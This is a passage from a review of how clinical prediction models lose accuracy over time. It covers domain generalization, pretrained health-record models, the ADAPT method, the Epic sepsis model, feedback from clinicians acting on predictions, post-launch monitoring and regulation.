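Ordinary training pools all past patients and minimizes the average error, so a model can rely on a pattern that held in only some of the years. Suppose patients with a certain diagnosis code had a 40% risk in one period and a 20% risk in the next, while the effect of earlier admissions stayed the same. A pooled model would give patients with the code a risk of about 30%. A model restricted to stable patterns would ignore the code and use the admissions. It would predict past patients slightly less well, but its predictions would not be affected if the code's meaning changed again.

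Machine-learning researchers call each period or hospital a *domain*. They call training a model on several domains for use in an unseen one *domain generalization*. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested five such methods on intensive-care patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. They grouped the patients into four three-year periods and trained neural networks to predict four outcomes from the data available four hours after admission.

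| Method | What it adds to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | A search for a summary of the patient from which one formula predicts best in every period |
| Correlation alignment | A penalty if the averages and correlations of the network's internal numbers differ between periods |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | A penalty if the distribution of predictions differs between periods |
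| Adversarial learning | A penalty if a second network can tell the period from the internal numbers |
| Group distributionally robust optimization | Extra weight on the period with the largest error |

The three methods in the middle of the table don't need outcomes for recent patients, so they might avoid label delay. Guo and colleagues also trained these methods with 100 to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 whose outcomes they withheld. This is called *unsupervised domain adaptation*.

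An ordinary network was trained on data from 2008–2010 and then frozen. By 2017–2019, its AUROC for predicting sepsis had fallen by 0.090. It also declined for stays of more than three days, but less for death and the need for a ventilator. The methods designed to last without retraining, trained on data from 2008–2016, did no better than ordinary training on the same years. The next table shows the result for 100 patients from 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%.

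| Training | Sepsis patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| Ordinary, 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| Adversarial, 2008–2016 plus 1,500 recent patients without outcomes | 3 | 28 |
| Ordinary, 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

More recent data made a larger difference than any of the methods. Adding the patients of 2011–2016 raised the AUROC of ordinary training by up to 0.049, and a network trained only on 2017–2019 did better still, by up to 0.071. For sepsis, that network was trained on about 5,000 patients, compared with 12,000 for 2008–2016. As with the same-year models of Simon and colleagues, the 0.071 overstates what real retraining would gain. Training on recent data didn't always help for death and ventilation, which is consistent with the EMDOT results on records from the same hospital.

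The researchers chose the strength of each penalty on patients from 2014–2016, and the best setting was usually too weak to change the training much. Stronger penalties didn't help. One explanation is that matching the periods erases real differences between them. Sepsis affected 12.7% of the patients in 2008–2010 and 10.2% in 2011–2013, so the two groups should look different on average, and a network that makes them look alike loses information about risk.

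A second benchmark, *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), gave inconsistent results on the same hospital's records. Its models were trained on patients from 2008–2013 and tested on later ones. Four methods designed to learn patterns that stay constant over time raised the AUROC for death in hospital from 0.729 with ordinary training to between 0.762 and 0.780, but lowered accuracy for readmission within 15 days from 61.3% to about 57%. The AUROC of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three runs, so the gains in predicting death may be due to chance.

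The decline in that benchmark was also unusually steep, with the AUROC for predicting death falling from 0.909 on held-out patients from the training years to 0.729 on later patients. Yao and colleagues included only data on which performance falls substantially over time. Their clinical models used only diagnosis and treatment codes, and American hospitals changed their diagnosis codes during the test period.

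Newer methods have had more success, mainly with shifts between hospitals. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an AUROC for readmission of 0.513 with ordinary training, 0.621 with its own method and 0.693 for a model trained on the target hospitals. A data set with many hospitals gives such methods many domains to compare, while the Boston experiment had only three training periods. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) tests a shift over time by training on American patients from 2012–2021 and testing on later admissions. Methods that learn features shared by the earlier and later patients improved on ordinary training, but the two simplest improved very little.

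### Pretraining on unlabelled records

A hospital has far more records than patients with a known outcome for any one prediction. *Pretraining* makes use of all of them. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, did this with records from Stanford's hospitals in three steps:

1. They turned each record into a sequence of days, each with its codes for diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures. They then trained a neural network to predict each day's codes from the days before.
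2. They froze the network and used it to condense every patient's history into 800 numbers.
3. For each outcome, they fitted a logistic regression to those numbers.

The comparison model was a logistic regression fitted directly to the codes in the patient's record. The researchers trained both regressions on adult admissions from 2009–2012 and tested them on admissions from 2013–2016 and 2017–2021.

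| Outcome | Loss of AUROC, simple model | Loss of AUROC, pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more, average of the later periods | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care, 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days, 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

The paper's main result is that the pretrained model lost an average of 3% and the simple one 7% after five to nine years. The researchers calculated losses by subtraction, so 3% probably means that AUROC fell by 0.03. The average covers long stays and intensive care, the outcomes on which the simple model had visibly declined, but leaves out readmission, where the pretrained model declined more.

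The pretrained model also ranked patients better than the simple one in every period, for every outcome except readmission. This gain was larger than the gain in durability. Part of it came from the pretraining, because networks of the same design trained from scratch for each outcome ranked patients no better than the pretrained model and sometimes worse. Calibration was mixed, and for long stays and death the pretrained model was less well calibrated in 2017–2021 than the network trained from scratch.

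The way the researchers represented medical codes may have helped the model last. They attached broader categories to each code, so a record of impacted earwax in both ears also counts as an ear disorder. A new detailed code therefore still shares categories with old ones. The suicide models that kept working after the switch to ICD-10 also relied on broad categories.

BEHRT is similar in design to the Stanford network, but it deteriorated faster than the simple formulas in the English heart-disease study. This may be because developers of models like BEHRT usually readjust the whole network for each outcome, which could tie it more closely to the training years. The Stanford researchers froze their network and fitted only the final regression. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two data sets together.

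Guo and colleagues also increased the number of pretraining patients from 36,000 to 1.8 million. Their *transformer* models, which weigh all parts of a sequence against one another, kept improving on patients from 2020–2021 as the number grew. The larger pretraining sets also included more recent data, up to 2019 instead of 2012, so the improvement may come partly from newer data.

As of 2026, the evidence that pretrained health-record models age more slowly still comes mainly from this one hospital system. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* tested Stanford's pretrained model at a children's hospital in Toronto and on the Boston records. In Toronto it ranked patients by risk better than Boston's pretrained model did, and in Boston it did better than Toronto's. This is evidence that the model transfers between hospitals, but the study didn't follow the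 models over the years.

Outside medicine, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested models on American school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts in *Drift Happens*. Frozen pretrained networks also lost accuracy more gradually there than networks trained only on the task, but they were less accurate to begin with. At Stanford, the pretrained model was more accurate from the start, possibly because it had learned from the same hospitals' records. The portrait comparison also gives pretraining an advantage, because the portraits end in 2013 and the pretrained networks could have learned from later images.

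### ADAPT and mixtures of past years

In January 2026, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, proposed ADAPT, which prepares a model for a range of possible futures. It needs the coefficients of past models but no past patient records, which a hospital may no longer be allowed to share. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate regression to each past year and to half of the current year's patients.
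2. Form weighted averages of these sets of coefficients, with weights that add up to 1. Each average represents a possible future. Discard those that predict the other half of the current patients too badly.
3. For any model the hospital might use, find the remaining future in which it does worst compared with the current-year model. Choose the model whose worst case is least bad.

The limit in step 2 lies halfway between two errors, both measured on the held-out patients:

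limit = ½ × (error of current-year model + error of best mixture of past models)

Step 3 is hard to calculate exactly, but an approximation gives a simple answer. ADAPT takes the coefficients β that meet the limit and minimize

(β − β₀)ᵀ H (β − β₀)

where β₀ holds the current-year coefficients and the matrix H gives more weight to differences that change the predictions more. In other words, ADAPT chooses the acceptable model closest to the current one.

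Suppose, for illustration, that the current-year model has an error of 0.36 and the best mixture of past models has an error of 0.40, so the limit is 0.38. The current-year model meets the limit, and no other model can be closer to it, so ADAPT returns it unchanged. If the current-year model instead has an error of 0.40 and the mixture 0.36, the limit is still 0.38 and the current-year model exceeds it. ADAPT then moves towards the past models until the error falls to 0.38.

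The formulas imply that ADAPT alters a model only if past models predict today's patients better. This will happen mostly when one year's data contain few events and the current-year model is noisy. In the researchers' simulations, ADAPT and the current-year model converged as the current sample grew. Much of ADAPT's advantage probably comes from protection against noise.

#### Suicide risk at two health systems

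Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on 412,943 patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and 235,097 at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. The models predict whether a patient will attempt suicide in the year after a randomly chosen visit. The researchers built models at Mass General Brigham for each year from 2010 to 2020 and applied them at both hospital groups.

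They measured ageing by comparing an old model with a new one on the same patients:

ageing = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

The researchers divided the difference in AUROC between the new and old models by the new model's AUROC minus 0.5, the level expected by chance. This gives the share of useful ranking ability the old model has lost. If a new model has an AUROC of 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03 / 0.30 = 10%. They averaged this loss over all available pairs of years with the same gap.

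The experiments compared ADAPT with models trained on the current year alone, models trained on all years pooled, TransGLM and Maximin. TransGLM pulls the current year's coefficients towards those of similar past years. Maximin looks for a single model that does as well as possible in the past year where it performs worst.

| Method | Tested on the training year, Mass General Brigham | Older models tested on 2020, Mass General Brigham | Older models tested on 2020, Duke | Ageing after eight years, Mass General Brigham |
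|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.65% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.770 | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | Over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.16% |

The first three numeric columns show mean AUROCs. ADAPT's long-term AUROC (0.881) is higher than its same-year AUROC (0.815) because the 2020 patients were easier to rank; every method scored better on them.

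If both models started at an AUROC of 0.80, ageing of 17% would lower a single-year model to about 0.75, and ageing of 7.65% would lower ADAPT to about 0.78. The measure can mislead because it compares each method with its own new version. Maximin's new models were the worst of any method, yet it seems the most durable after eight years. ADAPT's result is more convincing because ADAPT started highest and lost less than every method except Maximin.

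In the test on 2020 patients, an ordinary pooled model trained on data up to 2015 reached an AUROC of 0.824, and ADAPT trained up to the same year reached 0.863. Refitting the pooled model on data up to 2019 raised its AUROC to 0.888. ADAPT achieved about 60% of that gain without the four additional years of data. In practice, the refitted model's training data would have ended before 2019 because outcome labels arrive late.

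The eight-year figures come from only three pairs of years, because the models date from 2010 to 2020. All three pairs span the coding switch of October 2015, so the figures reflect how well the methods worked after that switch more than how fast models age in general.

Xiong and colleagues report only the AUROC. Their data included every suicide attempt but only 20 other patients per attempt, so the predicted probabilities would need recalibration before use, as was the case at Vanderbilt. Step 3 also assumes that the mix of patients stays fixed, so the theory does not cover any shift in that mix at the two health systems, although the test results include its effect.

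### Updating step by step

Continual learning updates a model with each new batch of patients instead of refitting it from scratch. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned earlier. Some methods limit changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier patients, while others keep a small set of old cases and check each update against them.

Yao and colleagues included four continual-learning methods in their benchmark, and the clinical results were the opposite of those for methods that look for constant patterns. Accuracy for readmission rose from 61.3% to between 62.2% and 66.4%, but the AUROC for death fell from 0.729 to between 0.618 and 0.634. The training data contained only two periods, 2008–2010 and 2011–2013, so each method made a single update before the test. Predictions of death may have worsened because deaths are rare, and a model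 that forgets patients from the earlier period has few deaths left to learn from, though the benchmark can't confirm this.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to update a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their input monitor compares the model's predictions for the last 14 days with its predictions for earlier patients. It detected a shift in April 2020, although a test of the pandemic period as a whole found none. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, after which the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It detected no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive heart test.

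Some studies call repeated refitting "continual learning". In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) predicted weeks with severe high blood sugar for 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. They divided each of four data sets into six batches by date and refitted a logistic regression after each batch.

| Training data | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
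| First batch only, never updated | 0.59–0.62 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 |
| Random sample of all past batches, the size of one batch | 0.64–0.65 |
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 |

Refitting on just the latest batch did no better than keeping the frozen model, probably because the batch contained only about 17 to 30 patients. Refitting on a random sample of the same size from the whole history did as well as refitting on all of it, so a mixture of periods helped even without more data. Up to 7% of cases switched between high and low risk from one refit to the next.

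### Past changes as a test of future ones

All these methods learn from past changes, and the researchers tested them retrospectively on later changes. A predictor can be stable in every training year and change afterwards. At Perth Children's Hospital, the link between triage data and admission changed most after January 2022. A method that looked for constant patterns in earlier records would probably have kept the triage data.

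ADAPT has a similar limit. If a previous admission added between 0.8 and 1.2 to the log-odds in every past year, all the weighted averages lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the set excludes a future in which it adds 0.5, however poorly the model would perform there. The simulations partly built in the assumption that future coefficients are weighted averages of past ones, since each period's coefficients were a mixture of earlier ones plus random shocks. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other strategies.

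One possible solution is to train a model on simulated changes. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial data sets whose causal relationships change over time. The network takes a whole data set as input and makes predictions without further fitting. This removes the dependence on one hospital's history, but the model will do well only if the simulated changes resemble real ones.

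Developers can also unintentionally fit a method to the test. Subasri and colleagues compared many settings for how often to update, how much data to use and how sensitive the monitor should be. They appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months they then used to report an advantage over the frozen model, whereas a hospital would have had to choose its settings before the pandemic began.

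The results fit this concern. The two Boston benchmarks tested methods developed by other groups and found no consistent gain, while most of the favourable clinical results come from the methods' own developers. A fairer test would record the model and all its settings now and score it on later patients. Much of what this test needs already exists for ADAPT. The Duke records include more than 70,000 patients from 2022 to 2024, after the years in the published results, and the researchers could apply their 2020 model to these patients unchanged.

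## Evidence from models in live use

Almost all the results so far come from old records or from models whose predictions no clinician saw. In live use, a model can use only the data available at the time, before staff have completed or corrected the record. Staff may also act on the predictions and so change the outcomes later used to judge the model.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics can save lives. More than half of American hospitals use medical record software from Epic Systems, which also supplies a model that scores patients for sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

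Researchers at the University of Michigan's health system tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. The model gave an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

This apparent fast decline may not be due to time alone. The researchers studied later patients than Epic did, but those patients were also in a different hospital, and the researchers counted sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them says that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise, and the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins.

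Accuracy varies widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools tests on 922,754 patients and gives an average AUROC of 0.65, with chance explaining almost none of the variation between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

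A later test also counts against age as the main cause. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four American health systems that had switched to a second version of the model. The old version kept running in the background, hidden from staff. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on patients from 2023 to 2025, about ten years after the training data. A steady decline should have made it do worse than in 2018–2019. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Wong and colleagues used another definition of sepsis and excluded some patients who became ill within an hour of arrival.

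The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the same patients and beat the first at every site. This is weak evidence for retraining, because Epic had also replaced the regression model with gradient-boosted trees, and each health system had tuned the new model on its own past patients. Nobody tested the new model without local tuning or the old model with it. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

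### One year of patients, two data feeds

Ötles, Oh and colleagues at the same university separated the effect of time from the effect of the data feed in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021). Their model estimates each inpatient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They trained it on admissions from 2013–2017, froze it and ran it every day from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing staff the scores.

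The researchers had trained the model on data from a research database, which receives records a day to a week after staff enter them. Daily predictions required newer data, so they built a second feed with a delay of less than eight hours. After the year ended, they also extracted the same patients' records from the research database.

| Patients | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
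| July 2019–June 2020 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020–June 2021 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020–June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in time. The AUROC rose by 0.005, so the ranking did not visibly worsen over a year that included much of the pandemic. The last two rows differ only in the feed, and changing it lowered the AUROC by 0.016. With 188 infections in the year, either change could be due to chance.

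The Brier score changed mostly with time. The model's risk scores work as a ranking but not as probabilities, although Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair. Fewer than one patient in a hundred became infected, and a model that gave everyone the average risk would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. When an event is this rare, the Brier score is almost the same as the average squared prediction, so a value of 0.163 means that a typical patient's highest risk score was around 0.4. The higher Brier score means that the risk scores rose, as they did at the German community hospital. At a threshold set on earlier patients, the share of flagged patients who became infected fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

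The live and database feeds disagreed at least once on 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs. For most of these inputs, the disagreements were rare or the input had little weight in the model, but the differences in patients' earlier medication data affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced the live medication data with the database version for the first half of the study, the AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system also failed to run on ten days. Of the 46 patients whose live and database scores differed by more than 0.5, 41 had been in hospital during many of those days.

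Retraining this model on newer records from the research database would not have fixed the fault. The frozen models in earlier sections also used complete records, so they may perform slightly worse in live use than they did in those studies.

### Following models after launch

A change in how staff use a model can look like a loss of accuracy. In their paper on open questions, Davis and colleagues tracked two models in live use at Vanderbilt. The suicide-risk model's number needed to screen rose from 19 to 136 in February 2021, just after the hospital began applying it to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the number was 22.

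The other model, LACE+, predicts readmission, and Vanderbilt had calibrated it to its own patients. Its observed-to-expected ratio showed no trend for two and a half years from January 2018, then may have begun to fall. A fall could mean that the model had started to overestimate risk or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions. Updating the model on local data would hide such an improvement, because the ratio would return to 1 each time. Davis and colleagues therefore argue that a benchmark should be maintained at the widest relevant level, such as a whole country, so that a hospital can still tell when its results differ from the benchmark.

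Other live models have changed little. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a score that the American veterans' health system uses nationwide. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, the mix of patients shifted during one year of use but performance didn't change significantly, though a year is a short test. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts death after surgery, whose AUROC fell slightly but significantly in live use. The model was trained on inpatients and outpatients but tested live on only inpatients, so the narrower mix of patients could explain the fall.

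### How a successful model spoils its own data

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use the term *confounding medical interventions* for actions clinicians take in response to a prediction to prevent the predicted event. If these actions succeed, the record contains a high-risk patient who did not have the event.

In the example of forty invented patients, the risks of dropping out without help are 80, 40, 20 and 10% in groups A to D, and the clinic's model predicts these risks exactly. The clinic can make ten calls a year, and each call cuts a patient's risk to a quarter of its original level. Forty similar patients arrive every year.

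| Year and model | Group called | Dropout risk with the calls, A to D | Dropouts | Dropouts predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model not yet in use | None | 80, 40, 20, 10% | 15 | 15 |
| 2, original model | A | 20, 40, 20, 10% | 9 | 15 |
| 3, original model, frozen | A | 20, 40, 20, 10% | 9 | 15 |
| 3, model retrained on year 2 | B | 80, 10, 20, 10% | 12 | 9 |

In year 2, the calls prevent six dropouts, but judged by the records, the model appears to have failed. The records look the same as in the theory section's concept-drift example, where a new treatment worked only in group A. A comparison of the frozen model with a refitted one would again favour the refitted one.

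In year 3, the refitted model predicts a 20% risk for group A, because that was the group's risk with the calls, so the clinic calls group B instead. Without the calls, group A's risk returns to 80%, and three more patients drop out than if the clinic had kept the old model. If the clinic then used a model trained on year 3 alone, it would call group A again, and the calls would keep alternating between the two groups.

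Keeping the data from before the launch delays the error. A model trained on years 1 and 2 gives group A a risk of 50%, still higher than group B's. Each further year of successful calls lowers that average, so the two groups' predicted risks are equal in year 4 and group B's is higher in year 5. A sliding window drops the year without calls much sooner, so the usual reason for preferring recent data no longer holds.

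Recalibrating the intercept on year 2 data gives groups A to D predicted risks of 59, 19, 8 and 4%. The clinic still calls group A, so a programme with a fixed number of calls is unaffected. But the predicted risks for groups B, C and D are now less than half the correct values, and a clinic that phones everyone above 30% would no longer phone group B.

The damage depends on how well the treatment works. If a call cut risk by only a third, group A's risk would fall to 53% and the group would stay at the top after retraining. The list changes only when treatment lowers the treated patients' risk below that of the next group.

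Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt both orders, and the patient then enters the data as a correctly predicted case. They found that the sepsis rate at the four health systems had stayed in line with earlier years, which makes a large effect unlikely. But the old model was already triggering alerts before the switch, so the effect was present in those years too.

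### Replacing a score that doctors already use

Public Health Scotland faced this problem when it replaced version 3 of its SPARRA score, because the data for version 4 came from years when family doctors could act on version 3. Suppose version 3 gave high scores to people with repeated emergency visits, and doctors followed them up closely and prevented some admissions. Version 4 would then underestimate how likely these people are to be admitted without the extra care. Once it replaced version 3, their scores would fall and their doctors might stop that care.

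Liley and colleagues describe version 4 as an estimate of the risk that remains after doctors have responded to version 3. Ideally, a doctor would look at the old score, act on it, then look at the new one and act again. Because doctors don't have time for that, they propose showing only the higher of the two scores. In the invented clinic, this restores group A's 80%. In the Scottish data, the higher score had a slightly lower AUROC than version 4 alone (0.795 compared with 0.799) and slightly worse calibration.

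The higher score protects only against underestimating risk. If a new drug had really made group A safer, the rule would still assign those patients their old risk, and they would keep receiving calls that others need more. The two situations look the same in the data, because patients with high scores do well in both.

No one can measure how large the effect is in Scotland either, because doctors throughout the country have access to the scores and there is no comparison group. The evidence that version 4 stays accurate for three years comes from a model whose scores no doctor saw, so it doesn't show whether the model stays accurate when doctors can see the scores.

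### Home visits that nobody recorded

Feedback can occur without a model when staff already help the patients most at risk. In Mumbai, tuberculosis patients confirm each daily dose by calling a free number hidden under the pills. Health workers text or phone those who miss doses and visit some of them at home, but they seldom record what they did. *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (Killian, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used records of about 17,000 patients from this system.

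They describe a patient who misses a week of doses, receives a visit and then takes every dose the next week. The record includes both weeks but not the visit. A model trained on many such patients would learn that people who miss a week soon resume their doses, so anyone following its predictions would not visit them. Those predictions would be correct as long as the visits continued.

Killian and colleagues couldn't recover the missing records of visits, so they looked for days on which a visit was unlikely. The workers' screen marks a patient as needing high attention after four missed doses in seven days and medium attention after zero or one. With two or three missed doses, the mark doesn't change. Based on conversations with staff in Mumbai, the researchers assumed that workers visit only patients marked high. Their model therefore starts with patients marked medium and predicts the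 risk that they will miss doses over the next week. Under that assumption, no visit has influenced the four missed doses that move a patient from medium to high.

On past records, the model identified 21% more high-risk patients than the existing rule and would have allowed workers to step in before 76% more missed doses. It had not yet gone into use. The method depends on the assumption about who gets visits, and it does not help with patients already marked high. The data also include the effects of texts and phone calls, so the predictions hold only if workers keep texting and calling. Killian and colleagues accept this because texts and calls cost little, while a worker with a hundred patients can visit only a few.

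### Recording treatment and leaving some patients out

If staff record all interventions, an analyst can try to estimate what would have happened without them, for example by giving extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. This fails if there are no such patients. In the invented clinic, everyone in group A gets a call, so even with perfect records the analyst has no one from whom to estimate that group's risk without a call.

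A programme can create those patients by choosing some high-risk people at random and withholding the prediction. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) mention this option for cases where it is ethical. Estimating an 80% risk to within ten percentage points takes about 60 untreated patients. If a larger programme with the same risks calls 120 people a month and leaves out one in ten, it has enough after five months, plus the time until the outcomes are known.

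Each person left out is 60 percentage points more likely to drop out, but their call goes to someone in group B, whose risk falls by 30 points. The net result is about 18 extra dropouts. The clinic with forty patients would need 60 years at one person a year. Small programmes depend more on data from before the launch, and they have good reason to run a model for some months first without anyone seeing its predictions.

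### Monitoring only the untreated patients

Feng and colleagues ask whether a hospital can monitor a model without withholding anything, by looking only at patients who received standard care. In the invented clinic, those are the thirty people in groups B, C and D. The model's AUROC among them is 0.69 even though the model is exactly right, because the calls have removed the patients who were easiest to rank. Calibration is unaffected, since the model predicts seven dropouts among the thirty and seven occur. Tracking AUROC would therefore raise a false alarm, but comparing patients with the same predicted risk would not.

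The method assumes either that staff choose whom to treat using the prediction and other recorded facts, or that any unrecorded reasons bias the results by a constant amount. Suppose nurses also phone people in group B who sounded worried. The rest of group B then have a lower risk, so the model seems to overestimate. If nurses have always done this, the gap is constant and does not affect the monitor, but if they start when they lose faith in the model, the gap changes and the monitor can mislead.

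The monitor keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit it would rarely reach by chance. In simulations, it was slower to detect a change among high-risk patients when clinicians trusted the model more, because they treated nearly all of those patients, which removed them from the monitored group. A hospital that relies heavily on a model therefore has the least information about its accuracy for high-risk patients, the group for which it most needs that information.

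#### A calculator for nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues tried the method on 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a random forest on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea or vomiting after surgery from facts such as age, sex and smoking. They counted anyone who had received two or more anti-nausea drugs as having had extra care.

| | Frozen model | Model retrained after every ten patients |
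|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts | December 2019 | October 2020 |
| Share of new patients used for monitoring | All | 60% (the rest for retraining) |
| Alarm | Late 2020 | None |

The frozen model's running total began to climb in May 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 had affected many people's health. The study can't separate these causes. The retrained model's AUROC fell to 0.59 early in the pandemic and later recovered to 0.63, and the monitor detected no change in its calibration.

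This supports retraining, but the comparison favoured the retrained model. Its monitoring began five months after the apparent shift and included fewer patients who could reveal a fault. Feng and colleagues also set the alarm limit so that a model with no fault would still have a 20% chance of an alarm. The test replayed old records, so no clinician had responded to either model, and it doesn't show whether retraining stays safe once clinicians do. Feng and colleagues also assumed that outcomes are known at once, which is nearly true of nausea but not of a year's absence from care.

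### Who may change a model, and who checks it

A hospital that built its own model can update it. Davis and colleagues point out that a hospital with a purchased model may be unable to, because the licence can forbid recalibration and retraining, and the documentation may not explain how the developer trained the model. The hospital can then only switch the model off or wait for a new version. Some owners update their models regularly. For example, the American College of Surgeons revises its surgical risk models twice a year and tells users about recent changes in a banner on the calculator.

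For models that count as medical devices, the law also limits changes. A 2022 American law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, high-risk systems that continue to learn don't need a new assessment for changes the provider specified in advance. In Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to collect data on how their devices perform after sale.

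*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators urge continued monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor models routinely. Developers could satisfy a regulator by tracking only AUROC and miss the changes in calibration that most often affect frozen models.

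Published accounts of live models rarely describe checks by clinicians. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the model after launch. The review did not survey hospitals, and some teams may have had oversight that they didn't write about. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

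Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US have all been shifting oversight of medical AI in 2026 from approval towards real-world use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the FDA has hired ECRI, a patient-safety organization, to build a national system for tracking clinical AI. The agency has authorized more than 1,600 clinical AI devices. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027 to supply 12 months of data from models in use, so public results are still some way off.
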